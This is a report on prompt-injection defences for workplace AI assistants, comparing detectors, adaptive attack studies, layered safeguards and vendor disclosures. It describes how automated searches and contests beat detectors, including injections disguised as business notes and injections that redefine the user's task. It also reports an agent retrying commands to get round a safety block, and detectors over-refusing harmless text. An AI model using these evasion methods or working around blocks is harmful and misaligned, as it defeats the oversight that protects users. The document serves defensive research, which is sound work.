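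Some injections also look like ordinary business text. EchoLeak's email got past Microsoft's classifier by addressing its instructions to a human reader, and Pai's fake analyst comment was a plausible claim about a fund. The wording alone may not show whether a message is an injection, because the same request for a list of files could be proper from an auditor and suspicious from a delivery company. A judge could use the receiving company's records to tell them apart if the vendor gives it access, but the attacker may control a supplier's real account.

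### Surface cues

Developers train detectors on texts labelled as attacks or as harmless. If most of the attacks contain the word "ignore", a classifier can score well in training by flagging texts that contain it, without learning anything about the attacker's purpose.

Li and colleagues measured the false alarms that such shortcuts cause. They ran five trained detectors on nearly 4,000 ordinary harmless prompts and on the 113 NotInject sentences with three trigger words each. They ran the detectors again on those sentences with the trigger words removed. For comparison, they prompted two small language models to act as judges.

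| Detector | Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | Trigger-word sentences flagged | Same sentences flagged without the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| Fmops | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |
| Llama 3 8B as judge | 2.2% | 7.1% | Not reported |
| Mistral 7B as judge | 0.9% | 2.7% | Not reported |

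Removing the trigger words isolates their effect better than comparing the NotInject sentences with ordinary prompts, which differ in other ways too. Removal lowered ProtectAI's false alarm rate by 30 percentage points but Lakera Guard's by only 11. Lakera Guard still flagged almost half of the sentences without the words, so something else about them must have caused those false alarms. The paper's abstract attributes an increase of up to 50 points to a single trigger word, but each sentence had three, and removing them lowered the rate by at most 30 points.

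The two judges raised far fewer false alarms than most of the classifiers. However, this part of the study used only harmless text, so a detector that flagged nothing would have had a perfect score. The figures don't measure how many attacks any of the detectors would catch.

A commercial detector can also change a lot between tests. In 2024, Lakera Guard flagged 12.4 per cent of all 339 NotInject sentences. In the later test, it flagged 58.5 per cent of 113 of them. Those flags alone would be 19.5 per cent of the full set, so the product or its settings must have changed in between. PromptGuard changed in the other direction. Its first version flagged almost every NotInject sentence, while its second flagged about one in nine of the hardest group.

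The study's other two experiments tested main models trained to resist injections with methods called StruQ and SecAlign. Li and colleagues gave these models two unrelated exam questions in one prompt. On a general knowledge test, Llama 3 with StruQ failed to answer 6 per cent of the first questions and 90 per cent of the second. The Llama prompt put the second question in a field for data, so the model may have been right to ignore it. The Mistral prompt put both questions in the same field, but Mistral with StruQ still failed to answer 2.4 per cent of the first questions and 62.2 per cent of the second. Injections in training data often come late in the text, so the model had apparently learned to ignore whatever came second.

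In the last experiment, Llama 3's average accuracy on three sets of exam questions fell from 31.6 to 12.8 per cent with StruQ. The researchers attribute this to topics missing from the training data. But they did not compare accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar topics, so the fall could equally come from general damage to the model.

### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means a safeguard rejects so much harmless content that the product becomes less useful. Chen and colleagues compared ten detectors with their own, AEGIS, on seven language tasks, such as correcting grammar and summarising news. They used 100 harmless examples of each task and eight kinds of attack. The table shows six of the detectors and two of the attacks. The bare command adds an instruction to the text, and the other attack also includes an order to ignore the model's earlier instructions.

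| Detector | Harmless texts flagged | Bare commands missed | Commands to disregard instructions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 92.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Vicuna 7B as judge | About 61% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| Known-answer detection | About 50% | 9.7% | 9.2% |
| AEGIS | 2.9% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| PIGuard | 2.4% | 77.5% | 1.1% |
| ProtectAI, first version | 0.6% | 99.5% | 62.0% |

PIGuard missed 1 per cent of the attacks with the telltale phrase and more than three quarters of those without it. Its training had reduced the false alarms that trigger words cause, but it apparently still relied on such words to recognise attacks. The prompted judge, Vicuna 7B, did badly on both measures, but it is a small, old model. In the tests by Zhong and colleagues, GPT-3.5 flagged 7.1 per cent of harmless texts and missed 24.1 per cent of injections, so Vicuna's result is a poor guide to judges in general.

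AEGIS reads the main model's internal activations while it processes the text. From a few hundred examples, the researchers calculate the direction in which activations for instructions differ most reliably from those for plain information:

w ∝ Σ⁻¹ (μ_I − μ_K)

Here μ_I is the average activation for instructions and μ_K is the average for information. Σ is the covariance of the instruction activations, a measure of how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives less weight to features that vary from one instruction to the next, such as the choice of words. A text's score is its position along w, and AEGIS combines the scores from several layers of the model so that the result does not depend on noise in one layer. AEGIS adds about 120 milliseconds, compared with less than 10 for the small classifiers and more than 1,000 for the prompted judge.

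The paper's text gives AEGIS a false positive rate of 0.29 per cent, but the rate in its table is ten times as high, and only the higher rate fits the accuracy figures. Chen and colleagues also derive a formula for how quickly false alarms fall as more layers vote. The formula assumes that the layers err independently, which is doubtful because each layer works on the output of the one before.

AEGIS needs the main model's activations, which a vendor of workplace assistants cannot see if it rents a closed model. It is also designed to detect instructions of any kind, including a supplier's request that a customer confirm a delivery date. The harmless texts in the test were mostly short passages for language exercises, so AEGIS could flag more than 2.9 per cent of real business email.

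### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a company's assistants read one million messages, of which 100 contain an injection. Its detector catches 95 per cent of injections and has a false positive rate of 1 per cent, which is better than most of the results above.

| Messages | Total | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an injection | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
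| All | 1,000,000 | 10,094 | 989,906 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or 0.94 per cent. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of messages with an injection, d the share of injections the detector catches, and f the false positive rate. When injections are rare, f matters most. Raising d from 95 to 100 per cent would add five real alarms, while halving f would remove about 5,000 false ones.

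If the company blocks every flagged message, employees lose 9,999 harmless ones. If security staff spend two minutes on each alarm, they need about 336 hours. If employees have to approve each flagged message themselves, they may stop reading the alarms because almost all of them are false. At PIGuard's false positive rate in the test by Chen and colleagues, there would be about 24,000 false alarms instead of 10,000.

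For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless message in 10,500. The published tests are too small to show a rate that low. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, a detector that raised no false alarms on 5,000 harmless texts could still wrongly flag up to about 0.06 per cent of them in wider use, or some 600 in a million messages. Kang and colleagues report no false positives, but their result comes from only 537 different tasks.

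This arithmetic gives vendors a reason to raise the threshold, the score at which the detector flags a message. Suppose a higher threshold cuts the false positive rate to 0.1 per cent and the detection rate to 70 per cent. The company then gets about 1,000 false alarms instead of 9,999, but misses 30 injections instead of five. Customers notice at once that more of their mail arrives, but may never notice the 25 additional missed injections. Liu and colleagues warn that applications may eventually abandon a detector that raises many false alarms, so a vendor may consider a weaker detector better than one its customers switch off. This reasoning is based on incentives and doesn't show how any particular vendor has set its threshold.

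A vendor can also send only the flagged messages to a slower judge. With the same detector as a first step, the judge would check 10,094 messages instead of a million, which would take GPT-4o at its 2024 speed about 22 hours instead of 91 days. If the judge performed as it did in Li and Liu's test, and its errors were independent of the detector's, about 75 real alarms and 1,300 false ones would remain. In practice, the same wording may mislead both, so the judge would probably clear fewer false alarms. It would also never receive the five injections that the detector missed.

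## How well do the safeguards hold against attackers who adapt?

Most published error rates for spotlighting and detectors come from static tests. A real attacker whose first email fails can rewrite it and try again. When researchers gave attackers that chance, the attackers got past nearly every upstream safeguard in most scenarios. The number of attempts needed varied widely and was much higher for one recent model than for the others.

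### Twelve defences under attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, attacked twelve published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which users persuade a model to break its safety rules. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, some of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, raised the rate above 90 per cent for most of the defences.

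The researchers attacked most of the injection defences with an automated search. One language model proposed injections, software tried each on the defended agent, and a second model rated from 1 to 10 how close each one came to the attacker's goal. The first model then read a selection of earlier attempts with their ratings and wrote new ones. The search could make up to 800 queries per scenario. When it attacked a detector, it also received the detector's verdict and confidence score, which a vendor would not normally show an outsider. The researchers chose conditions that favoured the attacker because they wanted to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break.

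They ran the search on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, the benchmark of everyday office tasks. The table shows some of the results. Model Armor is Google's commercial detector.

| Defence | Static attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini | Tasks completed without attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
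| ProtectAI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |

An adaptive attack rate of 99 per cent means that the search found at least one working injection in 99 per cent of scenarios. The static test used a single fixed attack, so some of the increase comes from having more tries. ProtectAI's figures leave out tasks in which the detector had redacted the secret the attacker wanted, so they are not strictly comparable with the rest.

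Nasr and colleagues highlight a rise in the success rate of attacks against spotlighting, from 1 per cent for static attacks to more than 95 per cent for adaptive ones. The 1 per cent comes from a single model, Meta SecAlign, which its developers had already trained to resist injections. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting gave little protection even against static attacks. It seemed to help on GPT-5 Mini, where the adaptive search succeeded in 47 per cent of scenarios with spotlighting and 75 per cent without it. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search budget would also defeat GPT-5 Mini, but they did not test this.

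The paper describes spotlighting as a defence that uses delimiters, the form that spotlighting's inventors advise against. The result is therefore not direct evidence about the forms that use datamarking or base64 encoding.

The search got past three of the four detectors in at least 90 per cent of scenarios on Gemini 2.5 Pro. PIGuard resisted best, but the agent it protected completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended one. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notes, so a detector could have caught them only by flagging many harmless notes as well.

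DataSentinel, which checks whether a model can still repeat a secret key, failed in every case. The successful injections redefined the user's task instead of competing with it, so the detection model still repeated the key. Another defence, MELON, runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's and flags any tool call that appears in both runs. On Llama 3.3, the search beat MELON in 76 per cent of scenarios without information about how MELON worked, and in 95 per cent with it.

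The researchers also held a contest with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The participants as a group succeeded in all 29 scenarios that both they and the search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69 per cent. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75 per cent. But most single submissions failed. In the spotlighting challenge, fewer than 1 per cent of submissions against GPT-5 Mini worked, with or without spotlighting. On four of the six model configurations in that challenge, the success rate was higher with spotlighting than without it, though the challenge covered only one task.

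### A contest against an email assistant

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that came closer to a workplace product. Participants wrote emails to a simulated assistant, trying to make it send a specified message. The assistant had to retrieve the email, which then had to get past the defence and make the assistant use its email tool with the right recipient and content. At the hardest level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

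Participants knew which defence they faced and how it worked, but not the system prompt, the exact markers or the name of the tool. They could not read the assistant's answer, but the website showed them which stages each email had passed. Failed attempts carried no penalty.

The organisers, most of them from Microsoft, used four defences. Their version of spotlighting put random delimiters around the text and datamarked it by replacing each space with a random string. The other defences were Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier, a prompted judge and TaskTracker. TaskTracker compares a model's internal activations before and after the model reads the emails to detect whether its task has changed. The assistant ran on either Phi-3, a small open model, or GPT-4o-mini.

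In the first phase, from December 2024 to February 2025, 292 teams made 370,724 submissions. About 3,000 (0.8 per cent) succeeded. The detectors stopped another 21,400 that would otherwise have worked. Wording that got past a detector was often too weak to control the assistant. The assistant tried to use its email tool in response to 19 per cent of the emails the detectors flagged, but only 4 per cent of those they missed.

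A rate per submission depends partly on how much the teams experimented, so Abdelnabi and colleagues also report the share of teams that eventually beat each defence they attempted. These are the figures for GPT-4o-mini at the hardest level:

| Defence | Teams that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|
| Prompt Shields | 60.0% |
| Spotlighting | 52.9% |
| TaskTracker | 44.0% |
| Judge | 31.8% |
| All four together | 16.6% |

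More than half of the teams therefore beat a form of spotlighting that its inventors do recommend. With Phi-3, spotlighting stopped almost every attack when the assistant had many emails to read, but the organisers suspect the model could not process the marked text properly.

The judge also took the most submissions to beat. Across all levels, teams that beat it made an average of 506 submissions before their first success, compared with 159 for TaskTracker and 89 for Prompt Shields. The numbers varied widely between teams.

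For the second phase, in March and April 2025, the organisers updated the detectors, strengthened the system prompt and removed special tokens from incoming emails. They also blocked first-phase attacks and paraphrases of them. None of the 90,916 submissions beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o-mini. A screenshot of the leaderboard shows three solutions against the same defences on Phi-3. The share of distinct emails that triggered the email tool, whether or not a detector caught them, fell from about 15 per cent in the first phase to 10 per cent in the second.

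This is good evidence that several upstream safeguards together can withstand determined human attackers. But the second phase lasted only five weeks and drew far fewer submissions than the first. The organisers also changed so much at once that nobody can tell which measure was responsible for the result.

Some of the attacks also worked on newer models. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed contest emails unchanged on models that had not been in the contest. The emails succeeded 47 per cent of the time against GPT-5 mini and 23 per cent against GPT-5 with high reasoning, although GPT-5 had followed at most 0.2 per cent of injections on the usual benchmarks for agents. The researchers later had GPT-5.4 write 500 new attacks based on the contest's techniques. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2 without revision.

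### Attacks on the models of 2026

Google DeepMind ran the most recent large adaptive test, which Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) describe in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. Sixteen AI agents worked in pairs to find an injection, shared notes, and could see which attempts had come closest. Each agent could test 20 injections per scenario, for a total of 320. The table shows how often the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded across 100 scenarios.

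| Target model | Scenarios broken within 150 attempts | Scenarios broken within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 99% | 99% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted attacks far better than the other models, so an application vendor's choice of model can matter more than any marking or detector the vendor adds. The low scores of the three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek, also show that a capable model is not necessarily resistant. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models, reached the same conclusion.

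A model's resistance also depends on which model attacks it. Older Gemini Flash models almost never broke Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. A vendor's test result can therefore become outdated when a better attacking model appears, even if the product stays the same.

These rates don't directly measure a buyer's risk. The researchers switched off Google's defences outside the model, and their injections asked for an unrelated and usually harmless action, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a request to book a tutor. They did this to measure whether a model ignores outside instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model might refuse more often if the injection asked for confidential files. But an attacker can sometimes combine innocent-looking steps into a harmful result. The researchers also left out models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

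In a smaller test, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash through Google's cloud service with its outside defences switched on. A version of their attack that used GLM-5.3 succeeded in 6 of 80 AgentDojo scenarios within 25 attempts. This setup is closer to what a customer would buy, but the attacker was weaker and had fewer tries.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest in which 464 people made 272,000 attempts to attack 13 fairly recent models without added filters. Attackers saw the whole conversation up to the injection and usually had to keep the assistant's final answer from revealing the harmful action. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

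The organiser, the security company Gray Swan, has repeated the contest several times in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Gray Swan is also running a three-week bounty for attacks on production agents. The bounty could help show how complete products perform, not just the models inside them.

### What layers add

Kurakin and colleagues conclude that vendors should combine several defences. The simplest case for doing so is multiplication. If three layers miss attacks independently of one another, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is:

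share missed by all = m₁ × m₂ × m₃

Here m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses. Three layers that each miss 10 per cent would together miss 0.1 per cent.

The formula fails if the layers share a blind spot. Suppose 2 per cent of attacks look so much like ordinary business email that all three layers miss them, while the layers miss the rest independently. Each layer misses 10 per cent of attacks in total, but all three miss about 2 per cent, twenty times as much as the formula predicts. An attacker who adapts will write more emails like those that get through, so the share of attacks that all three miss will grow.

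The assumption can be checked with data from Abdelnabi and colleagues, who reran their detectors on 25,323 first-phase emails that had made the assistant try to send a message. The middle column below gives the product of the detectors' separate miss rates, and the last column gives the rate at which they missed the same emails. The two TaskTrackers use the same method on different models.

| Detectors | Missed if independent | Actually missed |
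|---|---|---|
| Classifier and first TaskTracker | 9.5% | 11.0% |
| Two TaskTrackers | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| Classifier and two TaskTrackers | 1.1% | 4.4% |
| Classifier, two TaskTrackers and judge | 0.007% | 0.2% |

The classifier and the first TaskTracker work in different ways, and their errors were almost independent. The two TaskTrackers' errors overlapped much more. If all four detectors' errors had been independent, together they would have missed about two of the 25,323 emails, but they missed about 50. That is still a very low rate, mostly because the judge missed only 0.6 per cent by itself.

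Adding detectors also increases false alarms, because a harmless email has to pass all of them. Of 1,000 real business emails, the judge wrongly flagged 5 per cent, and the four detectors together flagged 10 per cent. At the combined rate, a company whose assistants read 10,000 emails a day would have about 1,000 wrongly flagged daily.

Nasr and colleagues are more sceptical and say their attacks also got past combinations of detectors, but they publish results only for individual defences. LLMail-Inject tested a combination directly, and its results suggest that layering defences helps, especially when the layers work in different ways.

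### Repeated attempts

Attackers can make up for a low success rate by trying more often. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If another layer cuts the success rate to 0.1 per cent per attempt, the chance over 100 attempts falls to about 10 per cent, and the attacker would need about 1,000 attempts to reach 63 per cent again.

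Real attempts are not fully independent. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, successes rose roughly in line with attempts but clustered in particular scenarios. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts across 37 scenarios. If these had been evenly spread and independent, a success rate of 0.5 per cent would have left about seven scenarios unbroken, but 24 remained unbroken. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than average, and others much easier.

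The formula also leaves out what happens between attempts. A company that receives 50 suspicious emails from one supplier has a good chance of noticing if someone reads the alerts. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant can practise on a private account and send the company only the version that worked. That version may still fail because the company's mailbox and settings are different. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks, many failed even on the model where they had first worked.

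### The case for imperfect filters

Supporters of filters reply that most attackers are not researchers with 800 queries and access to the detector's scores. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, noting that detectors are easy to deploy and can stop unskilled or opportunistic attacks. A company also benefits if an attacker moves on to an easier target.

Filters hinder attackers who work by hand more than those who automate. Beating the judge took 506 submissions, which is a lot of work for someone typing each email. An automated search takes much less effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, it typically succeeded after 13 queries with no defence, 14 with spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. Even 46 queries cost very little, so the delay would hardly deter an attacker who has the software. Those who built the strongest attacks have mostly kept their code private, but this protection may not last as general models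 get better at finding injections.

Some newer defences report better results against adaptive attacks. Kang and colleagues tested their own defence, IntentGuard, against an attacker with full knowledge of how it works. IntentGuard checks whether a model plans to follow instructions from untrusted text. On web-browsing tasks, it reduced the success rate of one strong attack from 100 to 8.5 per cent on one model and from 73 to 11 per cent on another. But these were the inventors' own tests, and most of the twelve defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* had also done well in their inventors' tests.

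### Limiting what the assistant can do

Because some attacks may get past the earlier safeguards, vendors also use controls that limit the harm those attacks can do. The simplest is to narrow the assistant's permissions. An assistant that can read an employee's mailbox but not shared files cannot disclose the names of those files, whatever instructions an email contains. The drawback is that it also can't find a contract stored there when the employee asks for it.

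Permissions can also vary by task. With the kind of tool restriction that Yu and colleagues tested, a model asked for a summary need not have access to the file search or email tools.

Besides blocking outside images, a vendor can limit which websites the assistant may contact and allow messages only to approved recipients. An assistant restricted to colleagues' addresses can't send the file names to an attacker directly, but it can't reply to a supplier either. These limits hamper research on the open web most, because the useful sites are hard to list in advance.

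User approval leaves more of the assistant's abilities intact. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that frequent requests defeat the purpose of automation. Approval requests work best when they are rare and show exactly what will happen, such as the full message and its recipient. A description written by the assistant is less reliable because the injection may have influenced that too.

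### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current language models. They propose restricting the agent's design instead, so that once it has read untrusted text, that text cannot trigger any consequential action. Their six patterns give up different abilities in return for this protection:

| Pattern | How it works | What remains exposed or is lost |
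|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | The assistant cannot summarise or reason about what it finds |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes its actions before it reads outside text | An injection can change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | A document can cause a wrong answer about itself |
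| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, and another without tools reads the outside text | The second model can return a false value |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program first, and the program handles the outside text | An injection can change text that the program passes on |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | It mainly addresses injections in the request itself |

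For example, an employee might ask an assistant to find the delivery date in a supplier's email and send it to a colleague. Under the dual-model pattern, the planning model plans both steps before either model processes the email. A second model finds the date and stores it in a variable, and ordinary software inserts it into the message. The planning model never receives the email, so a request in the email for file names cannot make it search the files. The colleague will still receive a false date if the supplier gives one.

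CaMeL, a system by Debenedetti and colleagues, applies the code-then-execute pattern, in which the planning model writes a complete program that can call tools and pass untrusted text to models without tools. Nasr and colleagues left CaMeL and similar systems out of their adaptive tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of their scenarios. In those scenarios, the system would choose its actions before reading the injection, so rewording the injection could not change them. The researchers also said that these designs suit only some tasks and make agents noticeably less useful.

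*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes a more flexible approach, Microsoft's FIDES. It labels every piece of data with how far the system can trust it and who may read it. When the assistant combines data, the result keeps the restrictions of every source. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may receive a summary of both. If a model reads ten emails and one is untrusted, FIDES treats the model as working from untrusted data, and a fixed policy can then prevent it from writing to an outside address.

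This rule, applied strictly, would disable the assistant as soon as it opened an outsider's email. FIDES therefore keeps untrusted text in variables that the planning model can pass on without reading. If the planning model needs a fact from the text, a separate model without tools extracts it in a fixed format, such as a number or a yes or no, and the planning model receives only that answer.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues report that it completed 8 per cent more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o when the policies applied, and 16 per cent more on the reasoning model o1. With the policies switched off, FIDES reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3 per cent. Its protection depends on correct labels and policies. If a company marks a shared folder as trusted, FIDES will also treat an outsider's comment in that folder as trusted.

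Another team measured a much higher cost. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) compared the FIDES policy with its own, which tracks where each piece of data came from:

| Configuration | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's built-in defence alone | 83.7% | 14.1% |
| FIDES policy | 33.2% | 0.6% |
| Data-origin policy | 62.5% | 0.9% |

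The team ran the FIDES policy inside its own system and had an interest in the comparison, so the 33 per cent may understate what FIDES itself can do. But even under the team's preferred policy, the agent failed about a quarter of the tasks it completed with the built-in defence alone.

Much of this loss in usefulness is hard to avoid, because some legitimate tasks, such as making the changes a client lists in an email, require outside text to determine the next action. Kang and colleagues point out that these designs also offer little protection against an injection that only adds false information or a phishing link to a summary.

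## What do vendors disclose and promise today?

A buyer can rarely inspect a vendor's safeguards or test them against skilled attackers, so it has to rely on what the vendor publishes and on the contract. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic publicly describe their safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish attack success rates in system cards, the test reports that accompany new models. Google has published rates for its models in research papers, but its account of the defences in Workspace, its office software, includes none, and neither does Microsoft's account of its own defences. Standard contracts seldom require a vendor to pay when a safeguard fails.

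### What each company says it uses

The table draws on Microsoft's July 2025 description of its defences, *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and earlier post on agents, and Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5. A company may also use safeguards it does not mention.

| Company | Cleaning and HTML | Marking | Judging |
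|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Blocks some images and links that could leak data | Spotlighting | Prompt Shields, a classifier |
| Google (Workspace) | Sanitises web addresses | Not mentioned | Trained detectors and prompted models |
| OpenAI | Checks whether web addresses would send out data from the conversation | Not mentioned | A second model reviews some commands in Codex |
| Anthropic | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Probes on incoming tool results, and in some products a classifier on tool calls |

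The entries under cleaning mostly cover outgoing data. None of these documents lists which invisible characters or hidden HTML the company removes from incoming text.

Microsoft offers its customers the techniques it uses itself, but does not state which form of spotlighting protects Copilot. It also aims to keep customers safe even when an injection gets through. In Outlook, for example, Copilot can draft an email, but the employee has to approve and send it. EchoLeak exposed a gap in this second line of defence before Microsoft described it publicly, and SearchLeak exposed another gap eleven months after the description was published.

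Google manages its fixed rules from a central policy engine, so staff can respond to a new attack by changing a setting instead of retraining a detector. The rules cover web addresses, requests for the user's confirmation, and which tools an assistant may combine. For its detectors, Google generates variants of each attack it discovers, trains on some and keeps others for testing. It then simulates attacks on products such as Gmail and Docs, with and without a given defence. Buyers would want the results of this comparison, but Gavish reports only that training has made attacks on Gemini less successful, without giving a figure. Even good results would be weak evidence of protection against new kinds of attack, because the simulated attacks are variants of ones Google already knows.

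In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, a second model called Auto-review checks certain commands that would run outside a restricted area and blocks those it considers unsafe. When OpenAI tested how agents respond to a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round it in 5 per cent of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command. The newer GPT-6 Astra did not try in any run.

OpenAI also gives its agents a policy on when to ask for the user's approval. It tested the policy on simulated workplace software, using ambiguous tasks rather than injections. The policy reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8 to 8.0 per cent. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 per cent, and its rate of data leaks did not fall. Asking for approval seems to help more when a model's rate of unintended outcomes is high to begin with.

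Anthropic's main upstream safeguard is a set of probes that inspect tool results, such as a fetched web page, and flag apparent injections before the model acts on them. Auto mode, which some products offer, adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, the probes are always on and auto mode is optional.

A buyer who knows only that a product has safeguards cannot tell how well they work. In Anthropic's own tests of Claude for Chrome, a browser extension, the original safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 only from 8.0 to 7.6 per cent, while an improved set reduced it to 1.4 per cent. Anthropic gave an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment.

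### The published attack rates

These are the main prompt injection results for GPT-6 Astra and for Claude Opus 5 with extended thinking on.

| Model | Test | Attempts per scenario | Added safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's automated attacker | Not given | Not stated | 0.21% of attacks succeeded |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,810 attacks from Gray Swan | 15 | On | 8.5% chance of at least one success |
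| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 attacks from Gray Swan | 15 | Off | 2.0% chance of at least one success |
| Claude Opus 5 | 40 coding scenarios | 200 | Off, then probes on | 13 scenarios broken, then 4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14 scenarios operating a computer | 200 | Off, then probes on | 1 scenario broken, then 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 129 browser scenarios | 10 | Off, then auto mode on | 11 scenarios broken, then none |

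Gray Swan carried out the second test in the table. Anthropic tested its own model, but used Gray Swan's attacks in its first test and Gray Swan's attack software in the next two.

OpenAI's automated attacker is a model called GPT-Red. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), the company built it to find weaknesses faster than human testers could, and OpenAI's latest models had already reached the ceiling on commonly used tests. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red, so Astra may have been trained on attacks much like those in the test. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. It does not describe a similar separation for injections, which makes the 0.21 per cent harder to interpret.

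The browser results contain the strongest claim for added safeguards. Opus 4.8, the previous model, failed in 81 of the 129 scenarios without auto mode and in only one with it. Probes reduced failures less in the coding test, where Opus 4.8 without extended thinking failed in 38 of 40 scenarios without probes and 26 with them. Even a result of zero failures in the 129 browser scenarios is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3 per cent in similar scenarios, and the attacker had only ten attempts at each. Customers who use Claude Cowork without auto mode should not expect zero failures.

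Anthropic chose conditions that favour the attacker in some respects. Its attackers practised on the test scenarios, whereas a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up. But in the coding test, Anthropic tested its new models with an attacker that had practised on earlier ones. An attacker that had practised on Opus 5 might have done better.

Neither company's injection results include a false positive rate. Auto mode stopped every attack in the browser test, but the results do not show how many legitimate actions it would also have blocked, so a buyer can't tell how much it would interrupt ordinary work.

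### Why the rates do not form a ranking

Astra's 8.5 per cent and Opus 5's 2.0 per cent are not directly comparable. Both tests used Gray Swan's attacks and allowed 15 attempts, but OpenAI's figure is for 1,810 attacks and Anthropic's is for 1,130. GPT-5.6 Sol took both tests, and its rate was 27.0 per cent in OpenAI's card and 20.0 per cent in Anthropic's, so the choice of attacks, or some other difference in set-up, changed its result by seven percentage points.

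The two companies also treated safeguards differently. OpenAI reports Astra's result with safeguards on but doesn't explain what they were. Anthropic tested Claude without added safeguards and tested its competitors through their public services, which may have had safeguards that would have favoured them. The choice of attacks can also favour or penalise a model. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in the contest that produced the attacks, so some had already worked against it, and Anthropic warns that Gemini's result is not comparable with the others.

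Two tests can give very different results for the same models, as they do for these three from one family. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the models' rates on OpenAI's own test of indirect injection. The last column is from Anthropic's card.

| Model | OpenAI's test: attacks that succeeded | Gray Swan's attacks: at least one success in 15 attempts |
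|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.32% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.94% | 43.9% |

Luna resisted prompt injection best and Sol worst on OpenAI's test. The order was reversed on Gray Swan's test, where Luna failed more than twice as often as Sol. The differences on OpenAI's test are small and may be due to chance, but a buyer who chose Luna based on that test would have picked the model that did worst against Gray Swan's attacks.

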